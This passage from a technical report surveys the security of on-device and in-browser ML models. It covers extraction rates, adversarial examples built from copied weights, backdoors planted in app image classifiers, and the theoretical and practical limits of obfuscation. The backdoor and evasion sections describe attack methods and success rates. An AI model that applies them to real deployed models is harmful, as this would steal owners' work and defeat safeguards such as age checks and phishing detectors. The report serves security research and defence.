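For protected models, the researchers ran the apps and monitored their memory. Like a web page, an app has to decrypt its model before the runtime can load it, and many model formats contain recognisable markers that a program can search for. This fairly simple method recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they tested. If the same rate held for all protected apps, models could have been extracted from about 80% of the apps that contained them (the 41% without protection, plus 66% of the other 59%). This is partly extrapolation, but it suggests that encryption by itself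 prevented extraction in only a minority of apps.

A model that Sun and colleagues failed to recover was not necessarily safe. They used automated tools on many apps, whereas a competitor who wants one particular model can spend weeks on it, so the 66% is better read as what a low-effort attack achieved.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, tested whether an outsider can get useful answers from an app's model. Their tool finds the model in an app, traces the code that prepares data for the model and runs it, and writes a script that calls that code directly, so the outsider doesn't have to reconstruct the preprocessing. It worked on 1,250 (82.7%) of the 1,511 widely installed apps with on-device models that they tried.

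A larger study took 16,500 models from over 200,000 apps, which shows that collecting models can be automated on a large scale. The total doesn't measure the share of developers who tried to protect their models, and many of the files may be duplicates, since developers often use free public models unchanged.

All of these surveys make the industry look more careless than it is to some degree, because they count public models as unprotected. A developer who ships a public face detector, for example, has no reason to encrypt it. Sun and colleagues partly address this problem, since they found that most of the models they extracted were commercial products, for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

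#### What carries over to websites

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures on how many websites send their own models to visitors, how many of those sites encrypt or obfuscate the models, or how often an outsider can recover them.

Models on websites would be harder to count than models in apps. A crawler that opens a site's front page may never trigger the model. Google Meet doesn't need its background model until somebody turns on a camera in a call, and an age check starts only when a user asks for restricted content. Researchers would need accounts and would have to click through each site's features. They would also have to separate a site's own models from public ones and from models that the browser supplies.

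The recovery method of Sun and colleagues should carry over to browsers, and may be easier there. On a phone, the operating system normally stops one program from reading another's memory, so researchers have to modify the phone or the app first. A desktop browser's developer tools let the user pause a page's code and inspect its data. DeMistify's approach also has a close equivalent in browsers, because a visitor can call the page's own functions from the console.

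The protection rates for apps may not hold for the web. App developers have had years of warnings about copying, and some of the runtimes they use include tools for encrypting or packing a model. Web developers may protect their models less often, or they may keep anything valuable on a server, as Mayes said many companies do.

### Thefts that leave no public trace

The Meet case is known because the developers published their code and credited Google. Someone who copies a model for a competing product has strong reasons to keep it secret. To the owner, the copying may look like an ordinary visit, since the thief's browser requests the same files as everyone else's. If the thief then runs the model on a private server, outsiders see only its answers, and the owner would need a way to recognise them. The absence of well-documented thefts of browser models is therefore weak evidence that such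 thefts are rare.

Financial loss is even harder to observe. Sun and colleagues estimated that a leaked model could cost those affected millions of dollars, but this is an estimate of potential damage and not a loss that a company recorded. To measure a real loss, an owner would have to show that customers left or that a competitor saved money because of the copy. The developers who copied the Meet model saved themselves work, but that doesn't show that Google lost any users.

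In the age-check case too, a count of downloads would not show how many people got past the check, how many of them were children, or how many were adults who didn't want to film their faces. Discord could perhaps estimate these numbers by comparing the reports it accepted with what it knows about the accounts. Outsiders can't, because they have no way to distinguish users who passed with a false report from others who passed.

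## Experiments on attacks that use copied weights

The developers who copied Google Meet's model used it for the task Google built it to do. Someone with a copy can also search for inputs the model gets wrong, or retrain it to misbehave and try to pass it on to other people.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that attackers who can only query a model can still cause errors, but that access to its internals gives them finer control over its outputs. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the most damaging change to an input and can also alter the model itself.

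### Why gradients matter

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A common way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

x_new = P( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here x is the current picture and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus, so every pixel moves by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss. P then limits how far each pixel can end up from its original value. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker uses that answer as y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

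Suppose the toy digit model scores a picture of a 7 two points higher for "7" than for "3". Brightening a pixel changes this gap in proportion to the difference between that pixel's weights for "3" and "7". Suppose also that all 784 differences have size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and that every pixel can be made brighter or darker. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that favors "3" raises "3" relative to "7" by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, so the model now scores "3" higher than "7". If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical shift is only √784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.14.

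Without the weights, an attacker could work out which way to change each pixel by altering one pixel at a time and rerunning the model. Each step of the attack would then take 784 extra runs for this model, or about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. With the weights, one backward pass through the network gives the direction for every pixel. Good black-box methods need far fewer runs than altering pixels one at a time, but they still estimate what an attacker with the weights can calculate.

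### Turning phone models back into models with gradients

A TFLite file contains the weights and the graph, but TFLite has no function for calculating gradients. Earlier attacks on phone models therefore relied on a surrogate, a similar model whose gradients the attacker could calculate. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a tool that converts the TFLite file itself into a PyTorch model, so the attacker can calculate its gradients directly.

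They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 TFLite models. Existing tools could convert a model to ONNX and then to PyTorch, but this worked for only 16 of the 244. REOM repairs the ONNX version in between:

- Quantized models contain extra operators that turn stored integers into weights while the model runs. REOM does this arithmetic in advance and stores the results as ordinary weights.
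- Some phone operators have no equivalent that supports gradients. REOM rewrites them as basic steps, such as a division, an addition and a limit on the range.
- For a custom operator, REOM looks for standard operators with similar names. It runs the original and the candidate on 100 random inputs and accepts the candidate if the outputs nearly match.

REOM converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6%). All 18 failures came from custom or outdated operators. Two developers got past an obstacle of this kind in Google Meet's model by hand, so the failures probably reflect the limits of automatic conversion more than the safety of those models.

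Zhou and colleagues then calculated adversarial examples on the PyTorch copies of nine image classifiers and tested these examples on the original TFLite models. For comparison, they also used similar public models as surrogates, after training them further for the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified pictures that each PGD attack caused the original model to misclassify. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values.

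| Model's task | Copy, size 0.01 | Surrogate, size 0.01 | Copy, size 1.0 | Surrogate, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (ImageNet) | 89.03 | 4.56 | 99.65 | 10.23 |
| Plants | 72.31 | 2.64 | 99.92 | 41.40 |
| Cassava disease | 57.97 | 1.31 | 99.87 | 30.86 |
| Birds | 56.00 | 1.30 | 99.49 | 27.72 |
| Insects | 41.82 | 0.62 | 96.27 | 23.89 |
| Fruit | 2.90 | 0 | 99.55 | 4.02 |
| Skin cancer | 1.91 | 0 | 100.00 | 3.02 |
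| Plant disease | 0.80 | 0 | 100.00 | 1.96 |
| Sign language | 0.60 | 0 | 100.00 | 12.42 |

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks and defences, summarises the result as 89.03% for the copy against 10.23% for regular black-box techniques. Both numbers are in the original, but they cover only the ImageNet classifier and come from changes of different sizes. The copy achieved 89.03% with changes of size 0.01, while the surrogate reached 10.23% only with changes a hundred times larger. At equal sizes the copy's advantage is even greater. However, the ImageNet classifier was the easiest of the nine models to fool, and changes of size 0.01 hardly affected four of the others.

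At size 1.0, attacks based on the copies could also make a model give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded for 72% to nearly 100% of the pictures, depending on the model, while attacks based on surrogates succeeded for under 11% at best.

The word "black-box" is a little misleading here, because the surrogate attack doesn't query the target model to improve its pictures. Zhou and colleagues did run two attacks that rely on queries, but only to check that copies and originals behaved alike, and they allowed changes of size 15. The experiment therefore shows that a copy works better as a surrogate than a similar model does, but it doesn't measure how much a copy adds for someone who can query the model without limit, as a website's visitor can.

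Some of these changes may also be too small to use in practice. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a tool for testing models, warns that a change can disappear when input values are stored in 8 bits, as in most image files.

### Finding a model's public relative

An attacker may not need the deployed model's gradients if its developer started from a public model. Many developers do this through transfer learning. They take a network that someone else trained on a large collection of pictures, replace its last layer, and train some or all of the network on their own data. Any layers they don't train, called frozen layers, keep the public weights unchanged.

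Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, identified the public model an app's model was built from by comparing the extracted model with those on TensorFlow Hub, a public collection. They treated a match of at least 80% in structure as a sign of common origin. They then compared the weights layer by layer to find which layers the developer had frozen. Starting from the public model, they trained a small adversarial model to separate two classes, the one they wanted to attack and the one the app most often confused it with. They used this model to compute altered pictures, which they then tried on the app's model.

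In controlled tests, this approach fooled the target on 12% to 78% of pictures, depending on the task and method. Attacks calculated on the unmodified public model fooled it on 4% to 34%. Each test used only 50 pictures, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

They also examined 63,112 Android apps and found 53 with models adapted from public ones. They successfully attacked 38 of those apps (71.7%). For three apps, they reported the share of pictures on which the attack worked: 94% for melanoma, 76% for stop signs and 56% for 500-rupee notes. Most of the failed attacks on apps had practical causes, such as a missing list of class names or too few pictures of a rare disease.

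REOM has made this indirect approach less necessary for TFLite models, but it remains useful when a deployed model is hard to convert and still resembles a related public model. As a defence, Huang and Chen recommend disguising layer names, which their structural comparison depends on. The frozen weights would still match unless the developer changed them too.

### Hidden backdoors

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a pattern that the attacker adds to a picture. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models from phone apps without having the original training data.

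The researchers rebuilt each extracted model in Keras, copied the weights across and collected new pictures for its classes. A separate network hid a short string of text in some of the pictures as a faint pattern that differed from picture to picture. The researchers gave these pictures the wrong label they wanted the model to learn. After retraining, they converted the model back to its original format. Its graph was unchanged, so someone comparing the layers would see nothing odd.

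The researchers extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps and attacked the 11 image classifiers whose classes they could identify. On average, the trigger worked on 96.38% of pictures, while accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 91.22% to 91.15%. But a model for recognising pneumonia lost almost 5 percentage points, which a developer who retested it might notice.

A plain white square in the corner of the picture triggered the attack on 95.34% of pictures, almost as often as the faint pattern did. People are less likely to see the faint pattern, though. An older method, DeepPayload, adds a separate branch to the model's graph instead of retraining the weights. In the same tests, its attack worked on 83.88% of pictures and reduced normal accuracy to 87.90%.

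The attacker may not need to retrain the model either. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, describes a newer method, TYPHON, that calculates malicious values for selected weights without training. In all these cases the attacker still has to get the altered file onto someone else's device. On a phone, that usually means persuading people to install a modified app. On a website, replacing the file on a delivery network could be enough if the site doesn't check an integrity hash.

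### Three kinds of harm

#### Loss of intellectual property

There is strong evidence that copied models are useful. DeMistify had already shown that outsiders can get useful answers from most app models. The REOM experiments also show that a model can be moved to a different framework with little loss of accuracy, which changed by at most 1.36 percentage points on the nine classifiers.

A competitor could also adapt a copy. Wei and colleagues retrained 11 models to plant backdoors, and five of them became more accurate on normal pictures. The researchers trained and tested the models on pictures they had collected themselves, so the improvement might not extend to the apps' users. The result still suggests that a thief can continue training a model without the owner's data. None of these experiments measured owners' losses from copying.

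#### Evading a model that guards something

Laboratory evidence that copied weights help people fool a model is also strong, at least for pictures. Whether this causes harm depends on who supplies the input. Huang and colleagues argue that access to a phone model doesn't by itself make the whole system exploitable, because the phone's owner normally controls the model's input. In the skin-cancer app, for instance, patients photograph their own skin and have no reason to fool the model. An outsider would have to alter the picture between the camera and the model, and someone able to do that could perhaps alter the diagnosis directly.

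The danger is more realistic when the person supplying the input wants the wrong answer, such as a visitor facing an age check or a criminal who wants a browser's phishing detector to miss a page built to steal passwords. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested the neural network that Chrome uses to recognise phishing pages from their appearance. Their altered pages bypassed it completely and still looked convincing to people.

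That bypass is direct evidence from a browser, although by itself it doesn't show how much the weights helped. In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* (2020), Lei, Chen and colleagues considered earlier attacks less practical, partly because they assumed white-box access, and studied attacks by people with limited knowledge of the classifier. Tsiatsikas and colleagues review a method used on phones that recorded apps' answers, trained a substitute model on them and fooled ten real apps 66.6% of the time on average. Hiding the weights would not have prevented that attack.

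#### Leakage of training data

A copied model might also reveal information about the people whose data it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data, for example by checking whether the model's prediction for that record has unusually high confidence. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct an input from the model's outputs or internal values. An attacker with a private copy could run either attack for as long as they liked.

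There is little evidence that attackers can extract training data from copies of deployed models. Only two of the 17 attack papers in Tsiatsikas and colleagues' review concern data privacy, and neither takes training data from a copied model. One concerns federated learning, in which many devices help to train a shared model. It found that the server's operator could tell which user a sample of movement data came from with up to 92% accuracy. The other reconstructs pictures from the intermediate results that a device sends to a server, which exposes the user's input rather than the training data.

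Huang and colleagues list five types of attack on phone models, none of which covers training-data leakage. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a converted model for inversion, but they tested only adversarial examples. Both reviews cover a narrow field, so these gaps don't mean that the risk is small. The risk would matter most for a model trained on real medical records. The disease model that Duarte and colleagues put in a web page was trained on synthetic records, so a thief could not use it to expose a real patient.

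### Which results depend on the file format

REOM's 92.6% result comes from TFLite files in Android apps. It should apply fairly directly to websites that use LiteRT.js, which takes the same files. REOM converts TFLite models to ONNX before repairing them, so an attacker can skip that conversion on a site that uses ONNX Runtime Web. Zhou and colleagues also tried ten models in another format, Caffe2, and converted nine.

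TensorFlow.js can make the attacker's job easier still, because it is designed to let developers move models between Python and JavaScript (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2019). An attacker can convert a model in the "layers" format back to Keras, which can calculate gradients. REOM's method fails on models compiled into code that no longer contains recognisable operators, so it would not work directly on the graphics programs that WebLLM produces. An attacker would first have to recover the model from that code.

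Huang and Chen adapted their attack from TFLite to PyTorch's mobile format by changing the file names, function names and model collection it searched, then fooled two more apps. They mention the web only as a direction for future work. Their approach requires a related model to be publicly available, whatever format a website uses.

If a web page and a phone app run the same network with the same weights, an adversarial picture that fools one should usually fool the other, even if the model formats differ. Rounding and preprocessing can make a difference, since a page that shrinks or compresses a picture may remove a very small change. An attacker can allow for these steps by including them when computing the picture, and a visitor to the web page has already received the code that performs them.

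## Theoretical limits on hiding a program from its user

The attacks that used copied weights all began with a model the researchers could read. An ideal obfuscator would prevent this by turning the model into code that runs correctly but reveals nothing about how it works. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They have found a way to achieve a weaker form of protection, but it is far too slow for a neural network.

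### What perfect hiding would mean

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first published in 2001) defines an ideal called virtual black-box obfuscation. Under this ideal, anything someone can work out in reasonable time by reading, taking apart and running the obfuscated program, they could also work out from a black box, which only accepts inputs and returns outputs, like a model on a server.

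More exactly, let C be the program and O(C) its obfuscated version. O(C) must compute the same function as C, and its size may be at most polynomially larger. For every efficient attacker A there must also be an efficient simulator S such that

| Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1] | ≤ α

The attacker A reads the obfuscated code of a program C and answers a yes-or-no question about C, with 1 meaning yes. The simulator S answers the same question using only C's size and a black box that runs C. The difference α between their probabilities of answering 1 must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the program grows. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's size.

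Barak and colleagues considered only yes-or-no questions because a stricter definition fails at once. Anyone who holds the obfuscated program O(C) can produce a working program, O(C) itself, while someone with only black-box access to C often can't.

Even perfect obfuscation leaves a serious gap for a model's owner, because a visitor who receives the model can put it on another website without understanding it. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026), an introduction to the field by a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, also mentions that an obfuscated program can't stop anyone from copying it. Most of the people who reused Google Meet's model only needed to run it.

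### Why no method can hide every program

The impossibility proof uses a pair of programs designed to expose each other. Choose two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long (this α has nothing to do with the one above). The program C contains both:

C(x) = β if x = α, and k zeros otherwise

The program D takes another program P as its input and tests it:

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

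Someone who receives obfuscated versions of both programs can give C's code to D as input, and D will return 1, however unreadable the code is. Someone who has only black boxes for C and D has no code to give and would have to guess α. With k = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 10^22 years. Until a guess succeeds, C behaves exactly like a program that always returns zeros, so the black-box user will almost certainly never tell the two apart, while someone with the obfuscated code can do so immediately.

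To extend the result to a single program, Barak and colleagues joined C and D with a switch. The combined program runs C if the first input bit is 0 and D if it is 1. An attacker splits the obfuscated program in two and feeds one half to the other. Circuits were harder to handle because they accept inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated half might be too long. The researchers solved this with pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

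The full theorem also shows that, for some programs, an attacker can recover the entire original source code from any program that behaves the same way. This holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or the obfuscated program makes occasional mistakes. If factoring large numbers is hard, the theorem also covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, which makes it a simple artificial neuron. Under the same assumption, the theorem therefore rules out a universal obfuscator for neural networks, at least those built from threshold gates.

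Barak and colleagues' proof that some programs cannot be obfuscated does not show that any particular neural network is impossible to hide. Their counterexample, which they call "somewhat contrived", involves testing other programs for a secret string, and image classifiers are not trained to do that. They leave open whether some useful class of programs can be hidden, and whether obfuscation that meets a weaker definition could still protect software.

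*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) later narrowed the first of these openings by considering attackers who start with some extra information. It shows that if the weaker kind of obfuscation described next exists, virtual black-box obfuscation against such attackers fails for many ordinary cryptographic programs, including every family of pseudorandom functions. Trained classifiers are a different sort of program, and it is unclear whether the result applies to any of them.

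### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), concerns two circuits of the same size that give the same output for every input. If one of them is obfuscated, an efficient attacker who sees the result must be at most negligibly better than chance at telling which circuit it came from.

This definition implies that iO hides any secret that some equivalent program of the same size doesn't reveal. Obfuscating that equivalent program can't reveal the secret, since anyone could compute the obfuscated version from the program itself. An attacker can't tell this version from the obfuscated original, so the obfuscated original hides the secret too.

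iO is easy to achieve if efficiency doesn't matter. The survey *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) points out that an obfuscator can replace a program with a table listing its output for every possible input. This achieves iO because equivalent programs have identical tables. For the toy digit model, the table would have 2^784 rows, or about 10^236, even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white.

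Doing it efficiently took much longer. Researchers based their early constructions on assumptions invented for the purpose, and others broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. One of these, learning with errors, concerns a secret list of numbers s and a public matrix A. It holds that

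sA + e (mod p)

looks random to anyone who doesn't know s, where e is a list of small random errors. The second assumption is similar, but its errors are rare and can be large. The third concerns groups with a special multiplication-like map between them, and the fourth a very simple generator of random-looking bits. All four have to hold even against attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. Lin (2021), in a talk also titled *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, reduced the list to three.

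Whether obfuscation can be made secure against quantum computers is still an open question, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) call it the field's main one. They note that all the candidate schemes based on lattices, the mathematics behind learning with errors, need new assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

### The cost of hiding a neural network

The standard constructions build indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from functional encryption, in which a key tied to a function F lets its holder learn F(x) from an encrypted x, and nothing else about x. To run an obfuscated program, the user needs their input in encrypted form, which the program builds one bit at a time. Each step runs the encryption algorithm inside the previous step's decryption.

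The result is extraordinarily slow. In *Obfuscation (Part II)* (June 2026), Vitalik puts the running time somewhere above λ^10, where λ is a security parameter that designers usually set to 100 or 120. At λ = 100, that is more than 10^20. He adds that the estimated running time of one of these schemes would exceed the lifetime of the universe.

In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace the nested encryption with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster, so that it takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time. But the remaining decryption still requires an enormous amount of computation, and in a June 2026 revision they describe iO as "far from practical". The scheme also depends on newer and less tested assumptions.

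The Diamond iO software lagged behind the theory. According to *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025), it hid a key inside a program but not the whole program, and one central part could handle only linear operations. Neural networks also need nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Input length is a particular problem for models. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for the same line of work, set a 2026 target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits, which it describes as the first practical iO beyond the scale of lookup tables. At 8 bits per pixel, 64 bits can hold eight pixels, while the toy digit model takes 6,272 bits of input and a 224 × 224 colour picture is about 1.2 million bits.

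Long inputs also weaken the security proofs. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, explain that in every general construction known at the time, the proof's guarantee weakens exponentially with input length. Roughly, this is because the proof has to allow enough time to check that two programs agree on every possible input. Their scheme avoids this loss for programs that can be proved equivalent in a certain formal system. Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, have since built such a scheme from a weaker assumption.

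Researchers have made more progress on the size of obfuscated programs than on their speed. *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed how to keep the obfuscated program under twice the original size for a large class of programs. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues) proved under a standard assumption that a secure and efficient scheme must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a billion gates, that is about 3 percent, ignoring constant factors. This bound allows much less overhead in size than anyone can achieve today, but it doesn't address running time.

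A third approach, local mixing, lacks a proof that breaking it is at least as hard as solving a known hard problem. It turns a program into a circuit of simple logic gates, adds junk gates, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls this approach a "wild and risky bet". Confidence in it would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for the hash functions used to check downloaded files.

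### Copying a model from its answers

Even if perfect obfuscation added no overhead, the visitor could still query the model as a black box without limit, which is all that query-based extraction needs.

An attacker can recover every parameter of the toy digit model, z = xW + b, by choosing its inputs and reading its outputs. The attacker first enters a picture in which every pixel is 0, and the ten scores that come back are the biases b. Setting one pixel to 1 and leaving the rest at 0 then returns b plus that pixel's row of W, so subtracting b gives ten weights. Repeating this second step for each of the 784 pixels brings the total to 7,850 parameters in 785 runs, which take less than a second at a thousandth of a second per run.

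If the program returns only probabilities, the attack still works. Programs normally compute the probability of digit j as

p_j = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_0) + … + e^(z_9))

so ln(p_j / p_k) = z_j − z_k. The attacker learns the differences between scores but not the scores themselves. That is enough to build a copy with the same probabilities. Returning only the winning digit would force the attacker to make many more queries, to find where the answer changes from one digit to another.

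In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues used this equation-solving method to copy logistic regression models, which are about as simple as the toy model, through Amazon's online service. They copied decision trees from another service, BigML, using a separate method that searches for the paths through each tree.

Barak and colleagues observe that if someone can learn a function exactly from queries, obfuscating it is trivial, because the learned program itself counts as a perfect obfuscation. The toy model is such a function. Its weights, published in plain text, satisfy the virtual black-box definition because they reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn from 785 queries, yet publishing them gives the owner no protection.

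Networks with hidden layers are harder to copy exactly, but they leak in a similar way. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit:

f(x) = 5 · ReLU(2x − 4)

The output of a network with one input, x, and one hidden ReLU unit might be 0 until x reaches 2 and then rise by 10 each time x increases by 1. An attacker who tries enough inputs will find the bend and the slope, and can write down 10 · ReLU(x − 2), which is the same function. With many inputs and hidden units, each hidden unit produces a bend. With many layers, the bends interact, and exact recovery becomes much more difficult.

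An attacker who can't recover the weights can still train an imitation on the model's answers, as researchers have already done with models in phone apps. The imitation may be noticeably worse than the original, and the attacker needs suitable inputs to train it. Hiding the weights more thoroughly doesn't change either limitation.

### Why an equivalent copy is enough

In the last example the attacker never learned that the owner's weights were 5 and 2. This doesn't matter, because many different sets of weights give the same answers. Consider a network with one hidden layer:

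f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1·x + b1) + b2

Multiply everything that enters a hidden unit, including its bias, by a positive number c. Since ReLU(c·v) = c·ReLU(v) when c is positive, the unit's output also grows by a factor of c. Dividing the unit's outgoing weights by c cancels the change. With an input of 3, no biases and c = 10:

5 · ReLU(2 · 3) = 5 · 6 = 30

0.5 · ReLU(20 · 3) = 0.5 · 60 = 30

The factor has to be positive. With c = −1 the first step would give ReLU(−6) = 0, and the answer would be lost.

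The order of the hidden units is just as arbitrary. Swapping two rows of W1, the matching entries of b1 and the matching columns of W2 only changes the order in which the network adds up the same terms. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10^157 possible orders, each of which can be combined with any choice of scales. (Computers round their results, so the last digits may differ slightly.)

An owner could use this freedom to disguise a model before sending it to visitors. Some model obfuscation tools transform weights in related ways. The disguised file would no longer match the public model it came from, which would hinder the layer-by-layer comparison that Huang and Chen used. But a thief would still receive a network that works exactly as well as the original, and could retrain it.

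An analyst can also undo this disguise by scaling each hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and then sorting the units. This gives all these versions the same form, apart from rounding and ties. Both networks in the example become 10 · ReLU(x).

In the same example, iO guarantees only that nobody can tell whether the owner began with 5 and 2 or with 0.5 and 20, which a thief doesn't need to know. For this small family of one-unit networks, an obfuscator that rewrites each one as 10 · ReLU(x), with the appropriate number in place of 10, satisfies the definition of iO, even though anyone can read the result. For a large network that nobody can reconstruct from queries, iO might hide much more, perhaps enough to make retraining difficult, but it is hard to say how much.

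### What the theory implies about an attacker's costs

These theorems distinguish between attacks that take polynomial time and attacks that take longer, but an owner usually cares about smaller differences. Finding the gradient for a 224 × 224 colour picture takes one backward pass with the weights, or about 150,000 runs of the model without them. For a slow model, that might be the difference between a second and a day. Both methods take polynomial time, however, so even a perfect virtual black box could still let an attacker find the gradient.

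The impossibility result doesn't show that ordinary obfuscation is quick to undo, because its attack works on programs built to be vulnerable to it. A messy commercial program could still take an expert weeks to understand, and if the owner replaces the model every month, that delay may be worth paying for. But no theorem guarantees that a practical obfuscator will delay anyone. Vitalik Buterin compares such tools to the Caesar cipher, a simple shift of the alphabet, and says people regularly break them.

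Any delay from obfuscation would affect only attackers who need to understand or change the model. Someone who only wants to run it can copy the whole obfuscated program and use it elsewhere without reverse engineering it. The reverse engineering also needs to be done only once, because the first person to recover a usable model can publish it for others to download.

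## Tests of WebAssembly and code obfuscation as concealment

Model owners have to rely on experiments to estimate how long a practical obfuscator delays an attacker. Some of the experiments below ran JavaScript or WebAssembly in browsers. Those on compiled neural networks used programs for x86, the processor family in most desktops and servers, so their results apply only partly to the web.

### What compiling removes and what it leaves

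Suppose a developer writes this loop for the toy digit model, to add up one digit's score over the 784 pixels:

```
// Score one digit
for (let i = 0; i < 784; i++) {
  total += pixels[i] * weights[10 * i + digit];
}
```

In WebAssembly's text format, an unoptimised version could look like this:

```
(func (param i32 i32 f32) (result f32)
  (local i32)
  (loop
    (local.set 2 (f32.add (local.get 2)
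      (f32.mul (f32.load (local.get 0)) (f32.load (local.get 1)))))
    (local.set 0 (i32.add (local.get 0) (i32.const 4)))
    (local.set 1 (i32.add (local.get 1) (i32.const 40)))
    (br_if 0 (i32.ne (i32.const 784)
      (local.tee 3 (i32.add (local.get 3) (i32.const 1))))))
  (local.get 2))
```

The comment and the names "pixels", "weights" and "digit" are gone, but a reader can still see that the code multiplies pairs of 32-bit numbers and adds up the products over 784 steps. Variables 0 and 1 are positions in memory. At each step, the first moves forward 4 bytes, the size of one number, and the second moves 40 bytes, so it is stepping through an array with rows of ten numbers. The weight matrix is therefore 784 × 10. An optimising compiler would produce longer and messier code, but that code would still have to step through the same arrays.

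Compiling also leaves a visible boundary between the module and the page. A WebAssembly module can't use the browser's functions by itself. JavaScript "glue code" on the page has to load the module, pass in the functions it may call (its imports), and receive the functions the page may call (its exports). In the scripts tested for *The WASM Cloak* (2025), the page also received the module's memory, a single block of bytes, and read text directly out of it. A developer can leave the memory off the list of exports, but a visitor can edit the downloaded module file to put it back.

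The same study measured how much an observer can learn at this boundary. The researchers took real JavaScript that identifies visitors by small differences between their devices, translated as much of it as they could into WebAssembly, and tested existing detectors on the result. Detectors that analyse source code did worse, though retraining on newer data restored much of their accuracy. Browser extensions and built-in protections, which intercept calls to the browser's own functions, worked as well as before. A compiled model that uses the graphics processor is similarly exposed, because its weights and shaders must pass through calls that the visitor can record.

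### Compiling the runtime or the whole model

Compiling only the runtime, as Google Meet did, leaves the model in a separate file that visitors can download. To compile the model itself, a developer needs a deep learning compiler such as TVM, which turns each operator into machine code, but the weights still tend to stay separate. *LibSteal*, by Zhang, Wang and Wu, describes TVM's output as a code library, a text file that records how the layers connect, and a file of weights. A developer could pack all of this into one WebAssembly module. However, WebAssembly keeps constant data apart from instructions, so the toy model's 31,400 bytes of weights might well sit in the module in one continuous block.

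The code is also a tiny part of a compiled model. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, compiled a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and got 173,024 bytes of code and 44.7 million bytes of weights. Code obfuscation changes only the first number, less than 0.4% of the total. It can still make the weights harder to reuse, because someone who has them needs to know which operators to apply and in what order. (Changing the weights and graph before compiling is a separate method, model obfuscation.)

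### Four ways to obfuscate code

Renaming replaces a name such as "pixels" with "a" or "_0x4c0c". It barely slows the code, and nobody can recover the original names from the file, although a reader can often guess what a variable is for.

String encoding hides text in a script, including the names of functions. JavaScript lets a program write tf.loadGraphModel(…) as tf["loadGraphModel"](…), which turns the function's name into text. The obfuscator can then move the name into a table and replace it with a lookup such as tf[g(438)]. Obfuscator.IO, a popular tool, also rotates the table when the program starts, until a calculation on some of its entries gives a preset value, so a reader can't find a name just by counting down the table in the source code. String encoding makes the script hard to search, but a visitor can still record the call when it reaches the runtime.

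Control-flow flattening cuts a function into blocks and puts them all inside one loop. Each block ends by setting a number that a piece of code called the dispatcher uses to choose the next block, so loops and branches all look alike.

Virtualisation is the most extreme obfuscation technique. The obfuscator creates a new instruction set, translates the program into it, and supplies an interpreter to run it. An analyst has to understand the interpreter before they can understand the program.

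#### JSPro

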